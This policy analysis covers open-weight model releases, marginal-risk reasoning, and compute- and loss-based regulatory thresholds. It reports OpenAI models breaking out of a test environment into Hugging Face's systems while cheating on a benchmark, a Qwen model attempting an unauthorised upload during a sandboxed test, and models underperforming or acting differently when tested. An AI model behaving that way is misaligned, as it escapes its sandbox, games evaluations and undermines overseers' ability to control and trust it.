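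O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could filter its training data and let only trusted users connect the model to a database of the removed material. The developer would then control access through the model's ability to learn from its prompt, which is a weakness in an open model.

### Other open technical problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved problems in making open-weight models safer, and testing is one of the most basic. As far as they know, gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model whose developer has reported trying to fine-tune it for harmful purposes before release. For other models, the public has no estimate of T. Even a careful test gives only an upper limit on T, because somebody may later find a way to restore the ability with less data.

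Another problem is how to give people some of the benefits of open weights without releasing the whole model. A developer could publish most of a model and run the rest on its own servers. But attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part if it is small, and the user's computer and the developer's servers would have to exchange data for every token, which would slow the model down. A developer could also encrypt the weights so that people can use them without reading them, but this works only for models with tens of millions of parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has.

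Researchers also want to trace models after release. They can hide a watermark in the weights, or compare the weights of two models to see whether one descends from the other. Both methods require a copy of the modified model, and someone who runs it on a private computer has no reason to provide one.

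## Deciding whether to release weights

A little fine-tuning removes most safeguards from an open-weight model, so a developer that publishes weights has to assume that some users will have access to all of the model's capabilities. The decision also depends on what other models are available. If people can already download an equally capable model, or soon will be able to, keeping this one private gives no lasting protection.

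### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds beyond what people could already do without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed a test for it in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). An assessor names a specific threat, such as fraudulent emails, works out how much of that harm already happens and how well existing defences limit it, and then asks what an open model would add. A model that writes convincing emails from a fake bank may add little, because criminals can already write them and spam filters catch many of them whether a person or a model wrote them. Kapoor and colleagues found that existing research was not enough to establish the marginal risk for most kinds of misuse.

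When models become cheaper to reproduce, the comparison has to include what people will soon be able to do. Suppose others could build and publish an equal model in 12 months. Withholding then delays public access by 12 months. If others could do it in three months, withholding delays access by three. Let m be the number of months, h the harm that misuse of the open model would cause each month, and b the good that the open model would do each month:

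net benefit of withholding = m × (h − b)

Suppose that, until someone else releases an equal model, publishing the weights would cause 5 units of harm (h) and 3 units of benefit (b) a month. Withholding them is then worth 24 units if that takes 12 months, but only 6 if it takes three. Cheaper reproduction therefore makes the decision matter less without changing which choice is better. If somebody else will release an equal model soon anyway, both withholding and publishing achieve little, so the expected release is not a reason to publish, though people often treat it as one.

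The wait depends on how many developers can afford to catch up, so methods that cut compute as well as data shorten it most.

The effect of withholding weights also depends on the capability. Open models lag further behind closed ones in finding and exploiting software flaws than they do on Epoch AI's general index, so anyone who used that index to assess a hacking threat would underestimate what withholding achieves.

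### Testing before an irreversible release

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but open weights have "no undo button", as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) put it in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations. This difference matters most when nobody yet knows whether the model is dangerous.

Suppose a model does 1 unit of good a month, with a 5 percent chance that it also does 10 units of harm a month. Two months of testing would show whether it does this harm, and others will publish an equal model in m months. If the developer publishes at once, the expected net benefit over those m months is m × (1 − 0.05 × 10), or 0.5m. If it tests first and publishes only if the model is safe, the expected net benefit is 0.95 × (m − 2).

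| Months until others publish an equal model | Publish at once | Test first |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6.0 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 0.95 |

Testing first is better only if others are more than about 4.2 months behind. When others can reproduce a model faster, its developer therefore has less reason to test carefully, even though the model is as likely to be dangerous as before. But the table assumes that others will release their weights regardless of what the tests find. If the developer shared evidence of a serious danger and others then withheld their weights, testing would be worth much more.

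### People who could never train a model

The claim that "others could build this in three months" usually refers to other well-funded companies. Even Magic's half-million-dollar training run came after much more spending on earlier models. Running a published model costs far less than building one. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026).

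The calculation should therefore use the time until somebody publishes an equal model, which may be much longer than the time until somebody builds one. Suppose five companies could each build the model within three months of one another. Each could truthfully say that its release would bring public access forward by at most three months. If they all acted on this reasoning, the weights would become public almost at once, even though they might have stayed private for years if all five had held back.

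If assessors compare each release only with the previous one, they can also miss a gradual increase in risk. Ten releases that each raise a risk by 10 percent multiply it by 2.6. Assessors can guard against this by also comparing each model with what people could do at a fixed earlier date.

Releasing a model's weights can also help other developers build later models sooner. They can fine-tune the model, or distil it with fuller access than a closed model allows. The marginal risk of a release should include this effect, though it is hard to estimate in advance.

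### Why developers publish weights or keep them private

Developers also have commercial reasons to release weights. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba, China's largest cloud provider, gives away its Qwen models and sells computing and business software to go with them. Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen3 as the basis for its main language model, which may bring Alibaba cloud customers across Southeast Asia. DeepSeek has no large cloud business, but has reportedly installed models on the computers of Chinese public bodies. Meinhardt and colleagues think it is too early to tell how much money these strategies will make.

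A chip maker benefits from almost any popular model. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* that Nvidia has invested about $800 million in Reflection AI, the American start-up that released the open-weight model Beam in October. Nvidia can profit from Beam even if nobody pays to use it because, as Fortune (2026) notes, wider use of open models could increase Nvidia's chip sales.

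Open models also compete on price. AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service agent and that the coding company Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a version of Moonshot's Kimi. In October, the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese. This ranking overstates Chinese models' share of the whole market because, as Epoch AI points out, most Claude users probably don't go through OpenRouter.

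Researchers often want to publish because an open release earns them credit from colleagues abroad and because outsiders may find safety problems that internal testers missed.

The main commercial reason to withhold weights is to avoid losing revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic recover the cost of building models by selling access to them. Once weights are public, a hosting company can offer the same model without paying to train it, unless the licence prevents this. Meta listed seven such hosts on the day it released Muse Spark Open.

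### Reversals at Meta, Alibaba and Baidu

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published the essay "Open Source AI is the Path Forward" in July 2024, and Meta released Llama 4 with open weights the next year. But by April 2026 it was reportedly planning to keep its next generation closed, at least at first (Epoch AI). In October it returned to open weights with Muse Spark Open, under a licence that lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use. Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary, according to Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026).

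Alibaba has moved towards closed models. Qwen became the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, in September 2025. Less than a year later, TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported that the company planned to take a share of large commercial users' revenue from its next open-weight model. On 16 November 2026, Alibaba launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without publishing the weights. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) gives the model's price as $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens.

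Safety probably doesn't explain Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well models complete tasks on a computer's command line, Qwen4-Max scored 48.5 and Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3.1 scored 67.2. Alibaba reports better results than Kimi on other coding tests, but anyone can already download a strong coding model, so publishing Qwen4-Max would probably have added little risk. Alibaba can earn money from the model only by selling access or services.

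Baidu has changed course twice on releasing weights. Its chief executive was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until DeepSeek succeeded with R1. Baidu cited that success when it published the weights of Ernie 4.5 in June 2025, but five months later it introduced its next flagship, Ernie 5.0, as a proprietary model.

Baidu, Meta and Moonshot all seem to release weights more readily when they have little to lose. Baidu did so after a free rival had made its closed models harder to sell, and Meta releases a weaker model than its best. Moonshot makes the strongest open model but, unlike the other two, hasn't closed its flagship.

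### Whether cheaper training pays for open release

When a developer decides whether to release a model's weights, it has already paid for training. That cost matters earlier, when the developer decides whether to build the model. To decide on release, the developer has to compare what it could earn by selling access until someone else publishes an equally capable model with what it could earn indirectly from an open release.

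In the table's example, a closed model earns $10 million a month until an equally capable open model appears. Open release earns $40 million in total from cloud customers and other services. Developers split this sum evenly if several of them publish equally capable models.

| Situation | Training cost | Months until an equal open model | Profit if closed | Profit if open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new method | $100 million | 12 | $20 million | −$60 million |
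| The method cuts data and compute | $10 million | 3 | $20 million | $30 million |
| Same method, and five developers publish at once | $10 million | 0 | −$10 million | −$2 million |
| The method saves data by using more compute | $150 million | 18 | $30 million | −$110 million |

In the second row, open release becomes the more profitable choice because training is cheap and the developer gives up only three months of sales. In the third, so many developers can afford to publish that none of them recovers its costs. Some would stop, and the rest would need money from a government or from a business that profits from open release in other ways, as Nvidia does. A method that needs more compute makes open release harder to pay for and leaves fewer rivals to force a closed developer's prices down.

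The second row probably understates costs, because a method that makes only the final training run ten times cheaper would reduce the total cost by much less than tenfold.

### The case for openness

In July 2026, as American officials threatened sanctions over Kimi K3, companies that feared a crackdown on open models published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft and others, 2026). Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, promoted it on X, writing that the world needs both closed and open frontier models. The letter had 25 signatories on the first day (The Next Web, *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*, 2026) and more than 270 by 3 August, including OpenAI and Google but not Anthropic.

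The signatories argue that open weights create competition among cloud providers, chip makers and application developers as well as among the companies that train models. A customer that runs its own copy can't be locked in by one supplier. They also see safety advantages, because many independent researchers can examine an open model, and because one breach or hidden fault can affect everyone if they all depend on a few closed models.

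An incident that month supports their argument about defence. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's production systems while trying to cheat on a benchmark. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, commercial closed models refused to help for security reasons, so it used open models it could run itself, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). The company needed an open model good enough to analyse the logs, but it didn't need the most capable model in the world.

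Openness also makes it easier for outsiders to check a model's behaviour. In October, the Canadian developer Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Cohere competes with Qwen's developer, so others should repeat the test, which they can do on their own computers because the weights are public.

The signatories compare open weights to open-source software, which supports most of the internet. The comparison works well for competition but less well for security. A programmer can read source code, find a flaw and fix it, but nobody can read billions of parameters that way. Releasing a corrected model also doesn't change the copies already held by people who want to misuse them.

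Bill Gurley, a venture capitalist, has long argued that established companies welcome regulation because it keeps out competitors, and he sees the same danger in rules against open AI models. His argument is a good reason to ask who benefits from a proposed limit. But Nvidia and Meta also gain from the open models they support, so financial interest doesn't show which side is right.

### The case for a danger limit

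Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that open-weight models become harder to control as they grow more capable, because nobody can revoke or update the weights once they are released. Axios presents the break-in at Hugging Face as a test of this argument. The models involved belonged to OpenAI, so the incident shows that closed models can do damage too. But OpenAI could change or shut down its models afterwards, which it couldn't have done with copies on other people's computers.

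The letter's signatories agree that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that developers can't control them after release. They want protections tied to harms that have already happened. Özcan and colleagues want developers to release a model's weights only when there is credible evidence that its risks can be kept low. Waiting for proof of harm works reasonably well for products that a company can recall, and it seems fine for a model that writes better spam. But if a model might help somebody start an epidemic, waiting would mean learning of the danger too late to act.

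Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system in which a model becomes more open as the evidence of its safety gets stronger. They want government AI safety institutes to set risk thresholds and document how to test for them, using specific threat scenarios. A developer could then present a safety case, which combines a precise claim about the model with evidence and an argument linking the two. They recommend starting with interim standards because formal international ones would take too long.

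In one version, anyone could download a model that added little to existing open models and public information. If a model gave real help in a hazardous field but was also valuable for research, vetted institutions could get the weights. The developer would offer more dangerous models only through a monitored service and keep the most dangerous ones to itself. Özcan and colleagues' principle is compatible with other divisions, and the choice of thresholds would matter more than the number of tiers.

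Better learning methods are a problem for any such system. A model might pass its tests because restoring a dangerous ability takes more data than attackers have, then fail them two years later when a new method needs only a tenth as much. With its weights already released, nobody could move it back to a stricter tier. Testers could allow for this by fine-tuning the model with ten times as much data as they expect an attacker to have.

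Critics also object that a test shows only what the testers managed to get out of a model, so a developer can never prove that the model is safe. They add that small developers may be unable to pay for a safety case, and that the largest companies might influence the thresholds in their own favour. Public funding for the tests would help with the cost, and independent institutes would help limit companies' influence, but neither would remove the uncertainty about whether a model is safe.

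The system also depends on other developers applying similar limits. In May 2025, Anthropic warned that its closed model Claude Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Later that month, DeepSeek published an updated R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on an aggregate of benchmarks. Özcan and colleagues use this to show that one company can openly release capabilities that another withholds. They acknowledge that the benchmarks don't match Anthropic's risk measures, and that R1 may have been less useful for making weapons despite its higher average score.

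Voluntary testing has improved, but developers can still release weights before publishing their full evaluation. Özcan and colleagues criticised Meta for releasing Llama 4 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. For Muse Spark Open, Meta reported that the model met the framework's thresholds for release and published results with the weights, but said the full evaluation report would come later. If an outside expert found a serious mistake in that report, nobody could recall the weights.

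### The European Union's exemptions

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, inform companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 53 exempts free and open-source models from the first two duties. A model qualifies if its provider publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use, and if the licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model.

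The exemption doesn't apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. V4-Pro's pretraining alone used just under that amount. Providers of such models have to test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not they publish the weights. Protection against theft has little purpose once the weights are public, but the other duties still matter.

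The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 interpret "free and open-source" strictly. A model doesn't qualify if its licence forbids commercial use or limits the number of users, or if its provider charges for it. Muse Spark Open would therefore probably not qualify because of its limited commercial terms, and neither would a model released with the revenue share that Alibaba reportedly planned.

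The exemption therefore offers little to the most capable open models. Özcan and colleagues still worry that the Act could leave open models with less scrutiny than closed ones of similar ability. A developer can hardly monitor an open model after release, so the voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act emphasises safeguards and documentation beforehand.

### American policy

The United States treats its own open models differently from Chinese ones. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told the government to encourage American open-weight models. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that lets the government examine certain models in the 30 days before release if developers volunteer them. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American media, reports that the White House has left American open-weight models out. The tests cover only closed models with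 the most advanced hacking abilities, though an open model that made a sudden advance might be included later.

The government checks models that their developers could still withdraw, but not open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw once they are published. That irreversibility would suggest giving open-weight models priority instead. The current approach is defensible while American open models are clearly weaker than closed ones, but it would leave a serious gap if an American developer published the weights of a frontier model.

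Zhou reports that the United States had no general ban on Chinese open models as of October 2026. But Congress was considering limits on government use. On 1 October, two members of the House of Representatives introduced the China FIREWALL Act (H.R. 10670). It would stop federal agencies from buying or using AI models from "foreign entities of concern", or software that relies on those models, with exceptions for purposes such as security research. Section 1651 of the Senate's proposed defence bill would bar the Department of Defense from using models associated with ten named Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

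The Senate provision also covers models "substantially derived" from the restricted ones, for example through fine-tuning or distillation. Officials would have trouble applying this standard. Thomson Reuters says it "substantially retrained" the Qwen model it uses, and a distilled model needn't contain any of the original's weights. If a developer trained a model on a Chinese model's answers mixed with text from many other sources, officials would have to decide how many of those answers make it "substantially derived".

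By 20 November, the Trump administration was also considering a rule that would make companies publicly disclose whether they use Chinese models, according to AsiaOne. Officials hoped to discourage use of the models without a ban that might anger industry or Beijing, but it wasn't clear whether the plan had much support. In September, Reuters found that a federal website was itself using a Chinese model, from Alibaba, to help people search proposed regulations.

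These measures could reduce American dependence on Chinese suppliers and protect agencies from hidden faults in a model. They would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, because criminals don't need federal contracts and won't disclose which model they use.

### Chinese state support

China's government has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 national AI plan. It presents open models as a fairer alternative to American export controls and closed products, and its Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports sharing them across borders. A policy document on AI adoption encourages universities to count open-source work when evaluating academics. Some local governments also fund AI projects that work with open-source communities.

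Meinhardt and colleagues find that the Chinese state has helped the country's open models mostly by training engineers, funding research and supporting computing infrastructure. Direct subsidies don't explain the models' success. DeepSeek seems to have received little or no direct state support before its V3 model attracted attention.

The Chinese government could also change its mind about open models. It began a sudden crackdown on technology companies in late 2020, and has reportedly restricted travel by some DeepSeek executives. In December 2025, Meinhardt and colleagues saw no sign that a change was imminent, but thought that a major accident or a threat to national security could lead to quick limits on open models. So far, Alibaba's commercial decision has done more than any public order from Beijing to keep a Chinese flagship model private.

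### Restraint when others release

The effect of one country withholding weights depends on whether its models are ahead of the open models available elsewhere. If American developers keep the weights of their best models private, the public has to wait several months for an open model that can do the same things. But if the United States banned American open models that are weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro, people who wanted to misuse one could download Kimi instead. Honest users would switch too, and American developers would lose influence over the software that others build on.

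Restraint can also become less effective as training gets cheaper and more developers are able to publish. Suppose five developers can build a certain model and each has an independent 20 percent chance of publishing it within a year. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

Suppose five developers can build a model, and each independently has a 20 percent chance of releasing its weights. The chance that at least one releases them is 67 percent, and it falls to 36 percent if three developers promise not to and keep their promises. If a method that cuts both data and compute lets 20 developers build the model, three such promises reduce the chance only from 99 to 98 percent. Even if 15 of the 20 held back, the chance would still be 67 percent.

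## Rules and export controls based on computing power

Promises by a few developers achieve little once 20 developers can build the same model, so some governments have turned to law. Most of them use training compute to decide which models a law should cover. The EU, California and New York regulate models trained with more than a set number of FLOP, and the United States restricts exports of the chips used for training. These rules become less effective if new learning methods cut both data and compute, and more effective if the methods save data by using more compute.

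### Why regulators chose compute

A developer can work out a training run's compute before it starts, either from the number of parameters and tokens or from the number of chips, their speed and the running time. An inspector can check one calculation against the other. Nobody can test a model's capabilities before it exists, so a rule based on compute can apply earlier than one based on capabilities.

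Governments can also restrict access to compute. Customs officers can stop a shipment of chips, whereas any number of developers can read a paper or copy a dataset. The chips also come from only a few companies. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all the advanced ones, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest features.

Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips. An H100 running at 40 percent of its top speed performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP in three months. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would therefore need about 3,200 H100s for three months, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 32,000.

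Compute is not necessarily a good measure of danger. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* notes that the European Commission calls training compute an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities" but considers it the best approach for now. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) objected that lawmakers were assuming larger pretraining runs would remain the path to better AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length. Pretraining has since sped up again, so the assumption has held up better than Caputo expected, but reasoning models brought large gains that pretraining compute doesn't capture.

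### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must test and secure the model, notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or expecting to cross it, and explain how it estimated the compute, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million.

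Under Article 52, a provider can contest the presumption by arguing that its model is safe enough despite the compute used to train it, and the Commission can designate a model trained with less. Annex XIII lists the factors for the Commission to consider, including the size and quality of the dataset, benchmark results and the number of business users. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law.

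California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers of models above the threshold must publish a transparency report when they release a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also uses 10²⁶ FLOP, as reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心.

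### Counting post-training

Pretraining DeepSeek's V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 3 percent less than the EU threshold. But the EU also requires providers to count the compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. Any further training by the original provider, even after release, counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025).

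V4-Pro therefore crosses the threshold if everything after pretraining adds 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about 3 percent. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that post-training cost over 10 percent as much as pretraining for the earlier V3.2, and says the scale is comparable for V4 but gives no figure. If post-training added 10 percent to the FLOP, V4-Pro's total would be 1.07 × 10²⁵. The actual share may be lower, because developers use chips less efficiently when a model generates text during post-training. But it would have to be less than a third of that 10 percent for V4-Pro to stay below the threshold, so V4-Pro is probably a systemic-risk model under the Act.

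Other companies can modify V4-Pro heavily without taking on these duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, anyone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if they use more than a third of its original training compute, or about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for V4-Pro. The Commission wanted to exempt ordinary fine-tuning, which seems reasonable for a firm that teaches a model about its products.

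But a small amount of compute can change a model's abilities considerably. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) mentions institutions that did this with modest datasets and far less than a third of the original model's training compute. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* withstood up to about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning on biology. Training V4-Pro on that much text would take 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 1/36,000 of the amount that makes someone a provider.

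### How efficiency erodes a fixed threshold

If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today will take

10²⁵ / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP

in two years. At the price Magic paid for its half-million-dollar run, the cost would fall from about $32 million to $3.5 million. The table shows how much depends on the rate, which researchers can't yet estimate well. Its last column gives the time until a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today takes less than 10²⁵.

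| Yearly gain in efficiency | Compute after two years, starting from 10²⁵ | H100s needed to finish in three months | Time from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 800 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 360 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 10²³ | 32 | 1 year |

Some models already fall below the compute thresholds. Magic matched V4-Pro's pretraining loss with a sixtieth of the compute set as the EU threshold. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that this includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov replied in the same discussion that the largest models, Fable and Mythos, could have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

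SB 53 requires no transparency report for Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but a less careful company could stop. This gap in the law's coverage may widen. 机器之心 reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP for one training run. The developer would still need a lot of compute for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

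Anthropic has been proposing since June to lower the threshold for large developers to 10²⁵ FLOPs, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) from the technology site IT之家. McCandlish says that relying on 10²⁶ alone left the break-in at Hugging Face outside the rules, presumably because the OpenAI models involved were trained with less computing power. McCandlish also expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently.

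The proposal makes sense, but it would help for only about two years if the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. A government that kept lowering the threshold to follow a capability that takes 10²⁵ FLOP today would reach 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP after four years. That is close to the 10²³ FLOP at which the EU starts to treat a model as general-purpose. A training run of that size would cost about $400,000 at Magic's price, so the rule would then cover many ordinary companies.

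A compute threshold should rise as leading developers use more compute if lawmakers want to regulate the most capable models of the day, but fall as methods improve if they want to regulate every model above a certain level of danger. A fixed threshold gradually fails at both, so lawmakers have to choose between these aims whatever number they start with.

Specialised models may never come near a computing-power threshold. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compared two programs that find and outline an object in a picture from a description. UniLSeg, with 170 million parameters, scored 81.7 on a standard test, while Google's PaliGemma, with 3 billion parameters, scored 73.4. PaliGemma can do many other things, so the comparison is weak evidence about general models, but a small program that was good only at designing viruses could still be dangerous.

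Training with less compute also complicates international agreements. backslashN discusses a proposal called Plan A, under which developers would publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If a frontier model takes less compute than the plan's designers assumed, unmonitored clusters will become dangerous sooner. Nesov is less worried. By Nesov's rough guesses, Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are about three times as efficient, so an equally capable model would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. A secret cluster with 32,000 H100s would be hard to hide for long.

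### When saving data takes more compute

If a developer short of training text trained a model like V4-Pro with Q Labs' 170-fold increase in compute, the run would take about 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is 160 times the EU threshold and 16 times California's, and it would occupy over 500,000 H100s for three months. With the same increase, a model that normally takes 10²³ FLOP, 1 percent of the EU threshold, would also exceed that threshold.

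Compute rules work well against a developer in this position because it needs a large cluster. Hundreds of passes over the same text also take time, so governments would get more warning. A rule that limited the number of chips instead of total FLOP would be weaker. Min found that small batches on fewer chips can do better when a model repeats its data, so a patient developer could use a modest cluster for much longer.

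Training compute is harder to count for ensembles. Ten models that each took 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train took 9 × 10²⁵ in total, but their developer could present them as ten separate models, all below the EU threshold. If the developer then distilled them into one small model, a rule that counted the compute used to generate text for distillation, but not the compute used to train the ensemble, would miss most of the total. Regulators could close this gap by counting all the training that contributed to the final product.

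The developers most likely to use methods that reduce the need for data but not compute are leaders that have run out of fresh text, and their training runs would exceed the thresholds anyway. The developers that stay below the thresholds will mostly be followers whose methods cut both compute and data. Better learning methods could therefore make the rules stricter for the largest developers and irrelevant to a growing number of others.

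### Other ways to choose which models to regulate

Lawmakers could use something other than training compute, or combine it with another measure. Every option gives developers some way to escape.

| Trigger | What it measures | How a developer could get around it | Effect of methods that cut data and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | FLOP used to train a model | Stop just below the threshold, or divide the work among several models | More capable models escape each year |
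| Capability tests | What testers can get a finished model to do | Test without much effort, or train the model to do badly | Little, but testing starts only after training |
| Company size | Revenue or spending | Move the work to a smaller, separate company | Small developers with strong models escape |
| Training data | The amount or content of the text | Hide sources, or rewrite the text | Limits on amount cover fewer models each year |
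| Pretraining loss | How well a model predicts a chosen text | Make the loss look worse and rely on post-training | None, because loss already reflects better methods |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what lawmakers care about, but their results depend on the testers' money, time and skill. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) collects examples of users getting more out of a finished model than its training compute would suggest. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters matched OpenAI's larger o3-mini by producing many answers and combining them repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Specialised data can improve a model as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would.

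Goemans and colleagues suggest that testers ask what someone with given resources could achieve with a model in a given time, rather than look for the model's absolute limit. This question is easier to answer, though the answer keeps changing as methods improve. Testing is also getting harder in general, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn of this for the skills that AI research requires in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. A model may also behave differently if it recognises a test.

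Compute is still useful for deciding which models to test. Rules could require a quick, cheap test for every model above a low compute threshold and use the results to decide which models need a full evaluation. A small company would then face a modest cost instead of the whole set of duties.

Rules that apply to companies avoid the need to classify each model. Goemans and colleagues list them among the measures that should supplement rules on models. They can cover systems that a company uses but never sells, which a law that applied only at release would miss. In November, for example, an internal Anthropic model scored 186.3 on the company's version of Epoch AI's capability index, against 179.4 for its best released model.

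SB 53 already combines the two approaches, because its strictest duties apply only to developers that have both a model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and large revenue. It counts the revenue of affiliated companies, which makes these duties harder to escape by setting up a subsidiary. But a start-up with an excellent training method and few customers could still avoid them because it has little revenue. Spending would be a better measure for such a company, though Magic's half-million-dollar run suggests that the threshold would have to be low.

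Governments could also limit the total compute a company spends on improving AI capabilities across all its models. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to define what such a limit should cover. A company would have a reason to relabel capabilities research as safety work or product development. Counting all of the company's activities would be the simplest solution, but it would also limit safety research and discourage the company from giving outsiders access. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition that still counts doubtful cases as capabilities work. Such a limit would restrict experiments, which use most R&D compute, but a given amount of compute would still produce more progress each year.

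Gupta and colleagues want rules to cover the data as well as the model, because a small model trained on the right material can be dangerous. This is a persuasive case for rules on content, such as text about pathogens, but limits on the quantity of data would work badly. If a developer uses a tenth as much text and 170 times the compute, a threshold in tokens would class the result as a smaller model. Outsiders would also have trouble checking how much text a developer used, since copying a dataset leaves no trace comparable to a data centre's electricity consumption.

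### Limits on pretraining loss

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that developers compare and pace their progress by pretraining loss. They would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and each would promise not to go below a given loss until it could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

A limit on loss, unlike one on compute, still covers a model when a new method reduces the compute needed to train it. For example, if a method reaches with 10²⁴ FLOP a loss that used to take 10²⁵, the model falls below a compute threshold of 10²⁵. The limit on loss would also apply to a developer that reached the same loss through ensembles and repeated passes. Tenobrus, who works at METR, calls loss a better basis than compute for this reason, in a post that Don't Worry About the Vase quotes. Developers can also measure loss before they begin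 reinforcement learning, and it doesn't reach a ceiling as easily as benchmark scores do.

Kaplan replied on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and published Anthropic's, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Loss does not account for reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's own models show. The scores below are from Anthropic's capability index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
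|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Similarly, scores for three versions of Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140.5 while loss stayed at 0.279. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Kaplan's conclusion that loss sets a lower bound on capabilities but no upper bound.

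Kaplan also thinks developers could make their loss look worse with almost no downside. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of training, or train partly on a different objective, such as the one used for diffusion models. The finished product might be just as good after reinforcement learning, and customers don't choose products by their loss. By contrast, a company that wants to lower its capability score has to sell a worse product or lie about its capabilities, and auditors have a better chance of catching a lie.

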